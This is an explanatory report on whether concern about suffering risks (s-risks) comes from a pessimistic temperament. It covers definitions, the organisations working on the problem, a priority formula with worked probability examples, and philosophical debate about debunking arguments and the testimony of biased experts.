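# Is concern about suffering risks a product of pessimism?

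## What is concern about suffering risks, and where could temperament enter it?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. The usual examples lie far in the future and depend on technology that does not exist yet, such as the means to settle other planets or computer programs that can feel pain. A small group of researchers, many of them close to effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good), think that reducing these risks should be a leading priority. Critics have attacked their moral views and their forecasts. Some have also claimed that the researchers are depressed, that they dwell on the bad side of things, or that the field attracts gloomy people. These are forms of what this report calls the temperament charge, the claim that mood or personality, rather than evidence, explains why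 people worry about suffering risks.

Whether concern about suffering risks could be a product of pessimism depends on what the concerned person believes. The concern rests on more than one belief, and mood would not affect them all in the same way.

### What counts as a suffering risk

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the standard definition of suffering risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean large relative to the future suffering that we should expect anyway, or at least the part of it that we could affect. Max Daniel used a simpler threshold in *S-risks* (2017), a Center on Long-Term Risk talk for newcomers, where he described severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

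A future can meet one of these definitions but not another. A civilisation spread over many galaxies might contain more suffering from painful illnesses alone than Earth's whole past, even if nearly all its members lived well. It would pass Daniel's test, but that suffering might be no more than one should expect from a future that large. The probability therefore depends heavily on the definition, and two people who give very different numbers may have different events in mind. *‘S-risks’*, a 2022 profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, called it very likely that the future will contain suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen so far. It also guessed that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself.

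A suffering risk also need not make the future bad on the whole. Althaus and Gloor would count an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings as a suffering risk even if the future already contained 10^35 happy ones, or ten billion for every unhappy one. They accept that expected future happiness (the average over possible futures, weighted by probability) exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, if one gives the two equal weight. They are less confident about the median future, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely, extremely happy scenarios. So one of the field's central texts is compatible with thinking that the future will be good on average.

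Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorted the possibilities by how the suffering would come about:

- Agential risks are those in which someone inflicts suffering on purpose. In an escalating war, for instance, one side might threaten to bring about a worst-case outcome to make the other side yield, and then carry out the threat.
- Incidental risks are those in which suffering is a by-product. An advanced AI system might run huge numbers of simulated minds to predict how people will behave, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer.
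- Natural risks involve no powerful agent at all. The suffering of wild animals might turn out to be common on many planets.

Baumann finds the natural kind the least worrying, since nobody has observed any alien life. Writers on suffering risks often cite factory farming as a small-scale model of the incidental kind, but Baumann does not count it as a suffering risk that has already come true, because such a risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now. He offers all his scenarios as informed guesses for illustration. Daniel thought that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the worry about suffering risks, and that indifference, accident and conflict account for the rest.

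### Who works on them

Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) set out many of the scenarios that later writers discuss, and Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term. In 2013, as he was leaving a job as a software engineer at Microsoft, Tomasik helped to start the research group that is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. It concentrates on worst cases from advanced AI, especially conflict between powerful AI systems. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it asked donors for $400,000 towards the following year. The Center for Reducing Suffering, where Baumann and the writer Magnus Vinding work and which Tomasik advises, covers a wider range of questions about ethics and priorities. It is smaller still, and in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) it asked for $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff.

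In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than fifty people worldwide were working explicitly on suffering risks. In a field that small, self-selection could matter a lot. If the people who join a field already hold the view it studies, they may agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with their research.

### A moral view, a forecast and a decision

A person who prioritizes suffering risks may be relying on a moral view about how much suffering matters, a forecast that vast suffering is likely, and a decision to work on the problem. A person can have any one of these without the others, but critics tend not to distinguish them.

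The moral view is usually some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. In an introduction to the subject, Knutsson and Vinding say that no sharp line separates these views from others, and that they can include rights, duties and virtues as well as outcomes. One of these views is negative utilitarianism, on which we should minimise total suffering and give happiness no weight or much less. Knutsson and Vinding call a version "strong" if it gives happiness no weight and "weak" if it gives happiness some.

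Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong or bad to bring new people into existence. People often mention it alongside negative utilitarianism, but neither view implies the other. An antinatalist may object to having children because no child can consent to being born, and may have no opinion about space settlement. A negative utilitarian may welcome a birth if the child will grow up to prevent more suffering than she undergoes or causes. Vinding evidently distinguishes the two views as well, since his contribution on the subject to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) is subtitled "A case of suspicious convergence", which means that separate aims agree too conveniently.

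None of these moral views implies a forecast. Someone may think that suffering matters ten times as much as happiness but see little to fear because they expect future technology to abolish nearly all of it. Conversely, 80,000 Hours takes the possibility of enormous future suffering seriously without adopting a suffering-focused view. In 2026 it listed suffering risks among its "emerging priorities" rather than its core problems. Tomasik put the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%, but this estimate counts only suffering and leaves out happiness. An optimist who expects a vast and mostly joyful civilisation could therefore agree with it.

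Deciding to work on suffering risks requires further premises, all of which a cheerful person with conventional values could accept. Daniel rejected the argument that, because suffering risks are the worst risks, preventing them is the best thing to do. Badness is only one consideration, he said, and the effort would make no sense if the risks had zero probability or if nothing anyone did could help. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* concedes that the worst suffering risks seem much less likely than human extinction. It argues for working on them partly because few people do, which may leave easy opportunities untaken, and partly because avoiding the worst may be simpler than achieving a utopia. It also appeals to moral uncertainty, since people who disagree about what is good mostly agree that severe suffering is bad.

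### Priority as a product of four factors

A rough formula keeps these matters apart:

priority = probability × amount of suffering × moral weight × chance of making a difference

The probability is the chance that the event happens if nobody tries to prevent it, and the amount is how much suffering it would then involve. The moral weight is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering, so at a weight of 1 the two count equally. The last factor is the chance that one's efforts would prevent the event.

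Suppose Ana puts the probability of some suffering risk at 5% and gives suffering a weight of 1, while Ben puts the probability at 10% and gives suffering a weight of 3. They agree about everything else, including the amount of suffering and the chance of making a difference, so we can leave both out of the comparison. Ana's priority is then 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and Ben's is 0.10 × 3 = 0.30, six times as high.

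| | Probability | Moral weight | Chance of making a difference (Ana's estimate = 1) | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 10% | 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Ben with Ana's probability | 5% | 3 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Ben with Ana's moral weight | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ben, but half as hopeful about his efforts | 10% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Most of Ben and Ana's disagreement is moral. If someone proved to Ben that his 10% came from gloom and that the right figure was 5%, he would still rank the risk three times as high as Ana does.

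Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, also separates the normative question from the empirical one. He adds that with enough pessimism about the facts, even people without suffering-focused values would put preventing large-scale harm first. A charge of biased forecasting therefore threatens some people's reasons far more than others'. For someone with a weight of 1, the case for focusing on s-risks depends mostly on their probability. On views at the other extreme, no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. The moral weight is then in effect infinite, so the formula breaks down and it hardly matters whether the probability is 5% or 10%.

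The comparison with preventing human extinction has the same structure. Althaus and Gloor say that efforts to prevent extinction are good by a person's own values only if the ratio of happiness to suffering she expects in the future is greater than her "normative exchange rate", their term for the moral weight. Someone who expects ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering will want humanity to survive if her weight is 3, but with the same forecast and a weight of 30, she will doubt that it should.

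### Which factors a gloomy mood could move

The probability is the most obvious place for mood to enter. Nobody can calculate it, as the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* admits. The essay argues for taking the probability seriously because catastrophic suffering could come about by many independent routes, so the chance of at least one is much higher than the chance of any in particular. The arithmetic is sound, but the result is sensitive to small errors in the same direction. With ten independent routes at 0.5% each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^10, or just under 5%. At 1% each, it is just under 10%. Half a percentage point on each of ten guesses is enough to turn Ana's forecast into Ben's, and it is hard to see what argument could settle a difference that small. Each guess is a judgement call, a weighing of considerations that the person cannot support with further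 argument, and one would expect temperament to have the most influence on such judgements.

Psychologists have names for several ways this could happen. Negativity bias is the tendency of bad events to affect feeling, attention and memory more strongly than good ones, and it might make terrible futures easier to imagine. Pessimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of bad outcomes. Optimism bias is the opposite tendency, to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. If it is common, Ana's forecast may be the distorted one. Depressive realism is the hypothesis that depressed people judge some matters more accurately than others do. If that were true of forecasts like these, evidence of low mood in the field would count slightly in its favour.

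Mood might also affect the moral weight, though whether a value can be biased in the way a forecast can is a separate question. A critic who wants to discredit the forecast or the moral weight by pointing to its origin needs a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth.

A despondent person expects effort to fail, so gloom should lower their estimate of the chance of making a difference. This is a problem for the temperament charge, because a lower chance of helping makes the work a lower priority. If low mood doubled Ben's probability of a suffering risk occurring and also halved his confidence that he could help, his priority would stay the same. Gloom by itself is at least as likely to lead to resignation as to a career spent trying to prevent the worst. To explain the concern, a critic has to suppose that a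 mood makes someone more pessimistic about the future without reducing their confidence in their own work.

Only one of the four factors, the probability, could be checked against events. No event will show that suffering counts three times as much as happiness. Estimating the chance of making a difference requires comparing a world in which people made the effort with one in which they did not, and we will see only one of them. People would dispute the amount of suffering even after a catastrophe, since they would have to decide which animals or programs could suffer and how to add up the suffering of those that could.

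The probability can be checked only to a limited extent. An event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so Ben would not be refuted if it didn't. One can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, but that takes many forecasts by the same person. Tomasik's 70% is about the consequences of an event that may be centuries away, so for now any test of his calibration, or of his critics', would have to use their forecasts about other things.

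## Who says the concern comes from pessimism, and what do they claim?

Most recorded claims that concern about suffering comes from temperament are passing remarks, and most are about negative utilitarianism or antinatalism, not suffering risks. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) wrote that people who defend such an ethic are "often accused of being animated by depression", but he named no accusers. An anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* from 2015 includes a reply to people who wonder whether negative utilitarians tend to be depressed or cannot feel real pleasure.

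*The dismal dismissal of suffering-focused views* (Vinding, 2022) collects hostile comments by named people. Two of them amount to a psychological diagnosis. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, joked that it was time for another round of "Principled Negative Utilitarianism or Undiagnosed Major Depressive Disorder?" Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who has taught a university course on the psychology of effective altruism, told his Twitter followers, then more than 120,000, that "anti-natalism is neurotic self-hatred". The other comments are complaints about morals and character rather than mood. The writer Riva-Melissa Tez called both negative utilitarianism and anti-natalism "hate speech", and Daniel Faggella wrote that he would call negative utilitarianism cowardice if he didn't like so many negative utilitarians as people.

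Miller also offered an argument, aimed at David Benatar, the philosopher best known for defending antinatalism. Miller wrote that hundreds of studies find that almost everyone reports more good feeling than bad, so Benatar is in effect telling people that they are wrong about their own lives. Vinding replies that Benatar does give reasons to distrust such reports, but that his main claim is about value. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Neither a happiness survey nor a remark about neurosis can refute that claim.

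The philosopher Toby Ord criticises negative utilitarianism harshly in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) without bringing in anyone's temperament. He imagines a joyful utopia that loses almost all its happiness, so that its people have only the mild pleasures of potatoes and piped music, though nobody suffers. If happiness has no weight, nothing of value has been lost, but Ord says that you "would have to be crazy" to choose the diminished world. "Crazy" is insulting, but his argument is about what the theory implies and doesn't mention depression.

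Ord suspects that some people are drawn to negative utilitarianism because they want to give priority to the worst-off. He tests this by asking whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. If you would rather help the wretched person, you care about something besides suffering itself. Like the claim that the concern comes from a pessimistic temperament, this explains a belief by where it comes from, but readers can check Ord's explanation by thinking about the case.

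The example most closely tied to suffering risks is mild. In 2020 Baumann took public questions about his work, and one questioner brought up a Facebook poll of effective altruists. The most popular answer was that no amount of extreme happiness could make up for a day of drowning in lava. The questioner found this so strange that they wondered whether effective altruists might be "less happy in general". Baumann answered that prioritising suffering risks doesn't require such an extreme view, since giving suffering a fairly high but finite weight can be enough.

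It is hard to say how often people make the charge, because the evidence is anecdotal. Vinding's "often" is his impression as someone who has faced it. Others in effective altruism have said that people there are quicker to attribute pessimism to personality than they are to attribute optimism to it. One recalled hearing more often that worried people are depressed than that hopeful people are manic. In their 2024 introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding wrote that perhaps the most common allegation was that such views support destroying the world. They did not include depression in their list of misunderstandings.

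### What ridicule can and cannot do

Vinding objects to ridicule partly because it is rude, but mainly because it distorts judgement. Most people feel some pressure not to endorse a view that their intellectual peers call "crazy" or "monstrously toxic", and few notice the pressure. He describes an acquaintance who found antinatalism plausible and joined an introductory course on effective altruism. Another participant compared antinatalism to high-school atheism, "but edgier". The acquaintance felt unwelcome and lost interest in going further.

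This seems likely to happen, but it has no bearing on whether the charge is true, since a joke about undiagnosed depression could be both unkind and correct. Vinding doesn't ask critics to hold back, only to be even-handed and to describe the views accurately. Like the charge he objects to, his suggestion that people reject suffering-focused views partly because of social pressure is a claim about where a belief came from. Whether such claims ever count against a belief is a separate question, but the answer should be the same for both sides.

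The charge that pessimism distorts how people judge the evidence could mean that those who worry about suffering risks are depressed, that they share the general human tendency to focus on the bad, that their field selects for pessimists, or that their peers reward pessimism. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Depression

A good case for this version would start with the fact that depression can take away the capacity for pleasure. A depressed person who weighs happiness against suffering is comparing something they can barely imagine with something they feel every day. They might sincerely conclude that no amount of happiness could make up for agony, and build a careful theory on that judgement. The theory could contain no logical errors and still rest on a distorted comparison.

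This explanation requires that people with suffering-focused views be depressed more often than similar people with other views, and that depression be a cause of those views. On the first point, the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* allows that some negative utilitarians may be depressed, and asks whether depression is more common among them than among other utilitarians. It adds that others are very cheerful by disposition and simply find the philosophy appealing.

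Causation is harder to establish. Utilitarians discussed it in *Utilitarians and Depression*, a 2013 thread on the forum Felicifia. The opening post gave seven reasons why utilitarianism might go with depression and seven why it might protect against it. For example, trying to do as much good as possible can leave you feeling that you never do enough, but it also gives you a reason to look after yourself, because you can't help anyone if you collapse. One commenter guessed that depression leads to a concern with suffering instead, or that some third factor produces both. Another warned that a similar list could link depression to deontology, ethics based on duties and rules. According to the opening post, there were no statistics, and people who have experienced depression may notice it more in others. The thread was about utilitarians in general, most of whom give happiness full weight,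 so it is at best indirect evidence about concern with suffering risks.

Baumann guessed that values, more than forecasts, divide people who prioritise suffering risks from those who prioritise other long-term risks. He thought that someone who shared his factual beliefs but had values like those of William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, would probably not treat suffering risks as a top priority. If he is right, a critic who attributes the concern to depression would also need to show that depression had shaped the moral view and not just the forecasts.

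The moral view may be too common to be explained by unhappiness. In the same discussion, a reply to the question about unhappy effective altruists cited a small online survey by Tomasik, in which people were asked how many extra years of happy, youthful life they would want in exchange for burning in flames for one minute. More than 40% said no number of years would be enough. The sample was unrepresentative, and people can refuse the deal without holding the moral view. Still, the intuition behind the lava poll does not seem to be limited to a few unhappy philosophers.

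### A human tilt towards the bad

The economist Bryan Caplan made a broader accusation in a post for Econlib (2013). He observed that people often accuse each other of wishful thinking but hardly ever of the opposite vice, which he called "morbid thinking". He argued that most people don't notice morbid thinking because they do it themselves. News is mostly bad news, academics write about social problems, and people asked about their day usually mention the worst thing that happened. Gloom also seems no rarer in rich, safe places than in poor, dangerous ones. Caplan wasn't writing about suffering risks, but if he is right about people in general, there is no reason to exempt people who study those risks.

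His evidence is mostly about what people pay attention to, which can differ from what they believe. One reader pointed out under the post that after good news you can carry on as before, but after bad news you may have to change something and need the details. Someone could read only about disasters for that reason and still have an accurate idea of how common they are.

There is a stronger argument from evolution, which the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* sets out before trying to rebut it:

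1. A fatal injury costs an animal far more in lost offspring than a single mating gains it.
2. Natural selection has therefore probably made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures.
3. This is a fact about creatures with our history. The best pleasures that are possible at all may be as intense as the worst pains.
4. Our sense that suffering matters more than happiness reflects the lopsided sample that we happen to know, and we would give it up if we knew the full range.

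If future minds don't have to inherit our imbalance between pain and pleasure, the future could contain far more happiness than we would naturally expect. Carl Shulman argued this in a 2012 essay, assuming by default that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain.

In its reply, the Center grants that evolution has probably skewed our experience in this way, but denies that equal intensity would make pleasure and pain equally important. Someone can think that the absence of a possible pleasure harms nobody, however intense the pleasure would have been. The Center also points out that most of us are as unfamiliar with the worst suffering as with the greatest bliss, so knowing both better might shift our views in either direction. Evolution has presumably also given us a strong attachment to life, which would make us too ready to believe that life's pleasures outweigh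 its pains. And if intense suffering has helped animals to compete, it might do the same for the inhabitants of a competitive future.

A critic whose argument relies on a bias that everyone shares has to show that this bias outweighs opposing biases and persists after careful reflection.

Even then, if everyone has the tilt, it cannot explain why a few people work on suffering risks while nearly everyone else ignores them. It could still show that the worry is exaggerated.

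### Selection into the field

Self-selection could mislead outsiders even if every researcher were cheerful and reasoned well. Suppose 10,000 people hear the case for working on suffering risks, and each estimates the probability of such an outcome. The estimates average 2%, and only the fifty people whose estimates exceed 10% make a career of it. An outsider who consults the experts will find that they all put the probability above 10%, and won't hear from the 9,950 people with lower estimates.

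The same people would also write most of the literature. Someone who finds the case weak has little reason to spend a year refuting it, so the published arguments will lean towards concern even if most people who considered the question were unconvinced.

This becomes a claim about temperament only if the critic adds that personality explains why the fifty gave high estimates. The fifty might instead have known more or thought about the question for longer, in which case their figure would be better than the average. Some people similarly suspect that effective altruism as a whole attracts people high in neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), who then direct their worry at future threats. Others in the movement have the opposite impression, that the people they know are unusually keen on very good experiences as well as unusually troubled by bad ones. Neither side has offered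 evidence beyond these impressions.

Selection by prior belief is also normal. People who study volcanic eruptions presumably thought eruptions were worth studying before they started, and people who work to prevent human extinction may be those who already expected a good future. Critics therefore need to show that selection is stronger here than in the fields whose judgement they trust. Vinding is a counterexample to the simplest version of the criticism, since he says he used to be a classical utilitarian, who counted happiness and suffering equally, and rejected suffering-focused arguments out of hand. One case is weak evidence, but it would be useful to know how many of his colleagues changed their minds and how many were already convinced when they arrived.

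### Rewards for gloom

Caplan also described how a group could make its members gloomier. He wrote that someone who voices a hopeful view gets told to open their eyes, while someone who voices a morbid one hears "It's even worse than you say." This could matter a great deal in a small field. A researcher who concluded that suffering risks were negligible would undermine the case for her own job and disappoint the donors and colleagues who had supported her. These pressures could skew the field's conclusions without anyone being insincere, if people checked welcome conclusions less carefully than unwelcome ones.

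The obvious difficulty is that the rewards look small compared with the drawbacks. Even the two main organisations ask their donors for modest sums. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* suggests that voicing such views could damage a person's social life and career, and offers this as one reason philosophers have neglected them. The remarks Vinding collected make this believable. But a group can prize opinions that outsiders dislike, and outside hostility may make the approval of colleagues matter more. Ridicule could even strengthen the selection effect if it drives away people with mild sympathies, like Vinding's acquaintance, and leaves the most committed.

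This version of the claim is true only if approval depends on how grim a conclusion is rather than on how well it is argued. Baumann said publicly in 2020 that he might eventually decide that suffering risks should not be a top priority, because they could turn out to be too unlikely or too far off for anyone to influence. That is some evidence against a taboo on hopeful conclusions, though it is easier to admit that one might change one's mind than to change it. Better evidence would come from finding researchers who had sharply lowered their estimates of the risks and seeing whether they kept their funding and their friends.

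## If a belief comes from temperament, is that a reason to doubt it?

It can be, depending on what the belief rests on. You can check a written argument, unlike a hunch, without knowing anything about its author. If you take an expert's word for something, it matters whether she would have said it regardless of the evidence.

### Arguments that anyone can check

The ad hominem fallacy is rejecting an argument because of some fact about the person who makes it. The genetic fallacy is treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. Someone who says "you only worry about suffering risks because you're depressed", and gives no other argument, commits both.

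Karl Marx is said to have had an agonising skin disease that causes self-loathing, and Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses the suggestion that the disease may have given him his views on alienation. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to doubt those views merely because the suggestion turned out to be right. To reject them, we need to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave.

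Vinding expects some readers to dismiss his book on the grounds that "he is depressed, and hence wrong about value and ethics". He calls this an ad hominem fallacy with a false premise, since he and most people who know him consider him a happy person. He adds that such personal details shouldn't matter much, and he is right, because the book's arguments would be just as good or bad if he had been miserable when he wrote it.

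The earlier calculation about many independent routes to catastrophic suffering also comes out the same whether the person doing it is cheerful or in despair, and anyone can ask whether the routes really are independent. But checking the arithmetic won't show whether mood affected the probabilities that went into it.

Knowing what caused a belief doesn't always give us a reason to doubt it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines being asked why he thinks a friend's new baby is a boy. He might answer that he remembers the baby's name, Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory helps cause his belief and is also a good reason for it. Something similar could be true of a researcher who began to worry about the future after reading about factory farms. The reading upset her, but she also learned something from it about how people treat animals when they lose little by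 being cruel.

### When the origin matters

If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, the belief is unjustified, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls any process like this "off track". Most are not random. He mentions self-interest, vanity and pessimism as familiar examples, and describes a mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much. He gives debunking arguments a simple form:

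1. X explains why a person believes something.
2. X is an off-track process.
3. Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

The charge is that a gloomy mood or personality leads people to believe that suffering risks are likely enough, or bad enough, to deserve priority.

The first premise is harder to satisfy than it seems, because every belief has causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which casts no doubt on relativity. A debunking argument works only if the off-track cause produced the belief without help from anything that tracks the truth. If low mood led someone to read an essay on suffering risks, and its arguments then persuaded her, her mood casts no more doubt on her belief than Einstein's limited musical talent casts on relativity.

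A belief that began as a product of pessimism can also gain proper support later. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the influence that produced the belief also makes the supporting reasons look better than they are. Showing that the worry came before the arguments is not enough to show that the arguments are rationalisations.

Kahane argues that we can't always ignore biography and look only at the reasons for a belief, because reasons run out, often early in questions of value. It is hard to say what further principle could support the belief that pain is bad in itself. Many people simply find it obvious when they think about pain. If an intuition like this comes from something that doesn't track the truth, the belief may have no other support. The case for prioritising suffering risks also runs out of further reasons fairly quickly, both for the small probabilities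 people assign to each scenario and for the weight they give to suffering against happiness. So the temperament charge can't simply be dismissed as a fallacy.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks how much we should doubt a belief when we learn that something irrelevant influenced it. The paper starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He was later disturbed to notice that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction separates sentences that are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those that depend on how the world is. Irrelevant factors such as schooling and upbringing influence nearly everything we believe, so if they always made a belief irrational,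 we would have to give up most of what we think. But if they never did, we could rationally keep a belief even after learning that someone had hypnotised us into it.

Vavova's solution is to ask whether the new information makes error probable or only reminds us that it is possible. She imagines that you join an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for sick elderly people, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to say that hidden cues in the video made half the participants misread the data, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. There is now a 50% chance that you misread the data, so you should be less confident. You can't reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the unaffected half, because that assumes what you now have reason to doubt.

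The experimenter might also have misread the data for some unknown reason, but she has no evidence of this, so she needn't lower her confidence. Vavova's principle is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the belief and your arguments for it, to think you are mistaken. She rejects the stricter demand that you first prove your reliability, because hardly anyone could meet it.

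A researcher who is told that her worries might come from pessimism should lower her estimate of the risk only if there is evidence that pessimistic people overestimate risks like these and that she is pessimistic herself. How much she should lower it depends on how much such people typically overestimate. If they tend to put a 5% risk at 10%, she should halve her estimate rather than abandon it.

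White is more sceptical about this worry. On Vavova's account of his paper, he thinks that irrelevant influences trouble us only because they draw attention to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that other intelligent philosophers reject the distinction, but learning that his schooling explains why he accepts it gives him no further reason for doubt. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but we would still have reason to doubt ourselves. If White is right, the charge about temperament adds almost nothing. Researchers on suffering risks already know that most people who think about the future don't share their priorities, so they would only have to decide how much weight that disagreement deserves. Vavova's view seems better to me, because a bias can mislead us even when everyone shares it.

 

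It may also be possible for two people to reach different conclusions from the same evidence and both be rational. One juror might vote to convict and another to acquit without either making a mistake. Perhaps a gloomy forecaster and a cheerful one are in the same position. Vavova allows for this, but points out that people can still violate their own standards. For example, a researcher violates hers if she thinks every scenario deserves equal scrutiny but finds that she accepts the frightening ones more easily on bad days.

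Many real cases will fall somewhere in between. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence gives someone cause for worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the discovery still gives the person a practical reason to act. A researcher on suffering risks could sensibly redo her estimates some months later without looking at the old ones, or ask a colleague with a more optimistic temperament to make them independently.

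### What a gloomy expert's word is worth

Few people have time to work through the literature on suffering risks, so most who have a view on them rely partly on what researchers say. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that we get most of our beliefs from other people's word, and that we often reject what they tell us by attributing a bias to them. Rejecting testimony for this reason isn't a fallacy, because the word of someone who tends to report serious risks even when there are none is weak evidence that a risk is serious.

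Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a certain suffering risk is serious, and you consult a researcher with a neutral temperament. She raises an alarm 80% of the time when a risk is serious and 20% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, 100 of the risks would be serious, and she would raise the alarm for 80 of them and for 180 of the other 900. So 80 of her 260 alarms would be correct, and hearing one should raise your estimate from 10% to about 31%.

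Now suppose the researcher is gloomy and raises an alarm with probability 0.95 if the risk is serious and 0.8 if it isn't. In the same 1,000 cases, she would raise 95 correct alarms and 720 false ones. Only 95 of the 815 alarms would be correct, so her alarm should lift your estimate to about 12%.

A critic who shows that the researcher is gloomy has therefore removed nearly all the force of her warning, and your estimate returns almost to where it started. Even if she raised the alarm every time, you would be left with your original 10%. The estimate would fall below that only if she were more likely to raise the alarm when the risk is not serious than when it is, and nobody claims that gloom works like that. Kahane makes the general point that arguing that someone's belief is unjustified gives us no reason to believe the opposite. To show that the risk is negligible, the critic needs evidence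 about the risk.

If your starting figure of 10% came from the same gloomy researcher's earlier work, discounting her word undermines that number too. You would then have to find another starting point, which might be higher or lower.

Usually you won't know whether a researcher is gloomy. If you think she is equally likely to be gloomy or neutral, her alarm should raise your estimate to about 16%. This is below the midpoint between 12% and 31% because gloomy people raise more alarms, so her alarm also raises the chance that she is gloomy, from 50% to about 76%.

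A gloomy researcher's reassurance, on the other hand, is worth having. If she looks into a risk and raises no alarm, your estimate should fall from 10% to about 3%, just as it would if a neutral researcher had raised none. (The exact match is an accident of the numbers I chose for the example.)

 

Researchers publish their arguments, and the more of an argument readers can check for themselves, the less the researcher's temperament matters. It still matters somewhat, because a pessimist might describe ten ways for the future to go wrong and leave out ten ways in which people would probably prevent it. Each item on her list could be correct and the list as a whole still misleading. If pessimists are more likely to enter the field, its whole literature could be misleading in the same way.

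### The same suspicion about hope

People who expect a good future have causes for their beliefs too. Some participants in effective altruism have debated a debunking argument against optimistic longtermism, the view that we can predict our effect on the far future well enough to say that preventing human extinction would make it better. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whether humanity's survival would be good in the long run depends on a great many things, including what aliens might do and considerations that nobody has thought of yet.
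2. Two experts who knew all the arguments could still disagree, because weighing them takes judgement calls, and the two might make different ones.
3. Evolution may have influenced how people do this weighing. Ancestors who felt hopeful about humanity's future may have had more children than those who didn't.
4. That pressure would have favoured hope whether or not the future was going to be good, so the optimists' judgement calls may have no connection with the truth.

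The argument's proponent called these thoughts preliminary and didn't claim to have shown that evolution had this effect. The argument also doesn't support pessimism. If it works, the right response may be to have no opinion about whether humanity's survival would be good in the long run. The proponent targeted optimism because it is the more popular view.

Critics replied that there is no evidence of any such selection. Evolution can favour a belief only if the tendency to hold it is heritable and helped our ancestors reproduce. Evolution more plausibly gave people a desire for sex and an urge to look after their children than intuitions about the ethics of population size. Many people also feel that there is no particular reason to create more happy people, which would be surprising if evolution had pushed us towards wanting a larger population.

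The proponent answered that some selection of this kind is almost certain and only its strength is in doubt, since some people must have been more hopeful than others and had more children. Most people who feel neutral about creating happy people have no view about the far future. The people who do have a view mostly think that humanity's survival would be good, and that is what needs explaining.

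The critics have the stronger argument. Hopeful people may have had larger families, but that doesn't show that their hopefulness was heritable, or that hope about one's own children leads to optimism about the next billion years. One could claim "some selection" for almost any belief.

The critics also pointed out that the opposite story is just as easy to tell. Pessimism might have helped our ancestors notice dangers that optimists missed. Or evolution might have favoured having no opinion about the distant future, since thinking about it is hard work and rarely affects what people should do today. The proponent found it hard to believe that the view that humanity should shrink would spread as easily as the view that it should grow. A critic answered that this depends on what else people believe and what they can do about it. For example, optimists might be so busy preventing extinction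 that they have fewer children than pessimists.

The most general objection was that every belief requires judgement calls. Nobody can prove that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago, complete with false memories and fossils, yet it is reasonable to believe in the past. The proponent agreed that we can't do without judgement calls, and asked only whether these particular ones are reliable. Suppose Alice thinks it is good to have children only because this belief helped her ancestors reproduce. That explanation would seem to discredit her belief.

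One critic said that a belief's origin in temperament is not a reason to doubt it. Someone who learns that their belief came from temperament should look again at whether it is plausible, but they should have done that anyway. The critic argued that philosophical truths don't cause anything, so every philosophical belief has a causal explanation that doesn't involve its truth. If that were enough to debunk a belief, it would debunk all of philosophy, including the belief that debunking arguments work. The critic and their opponent eventually agreed on where they differed. The critic thought that there is no neutral way to show whose starting points are more credible, and that someone may still have good reason to keep their own.

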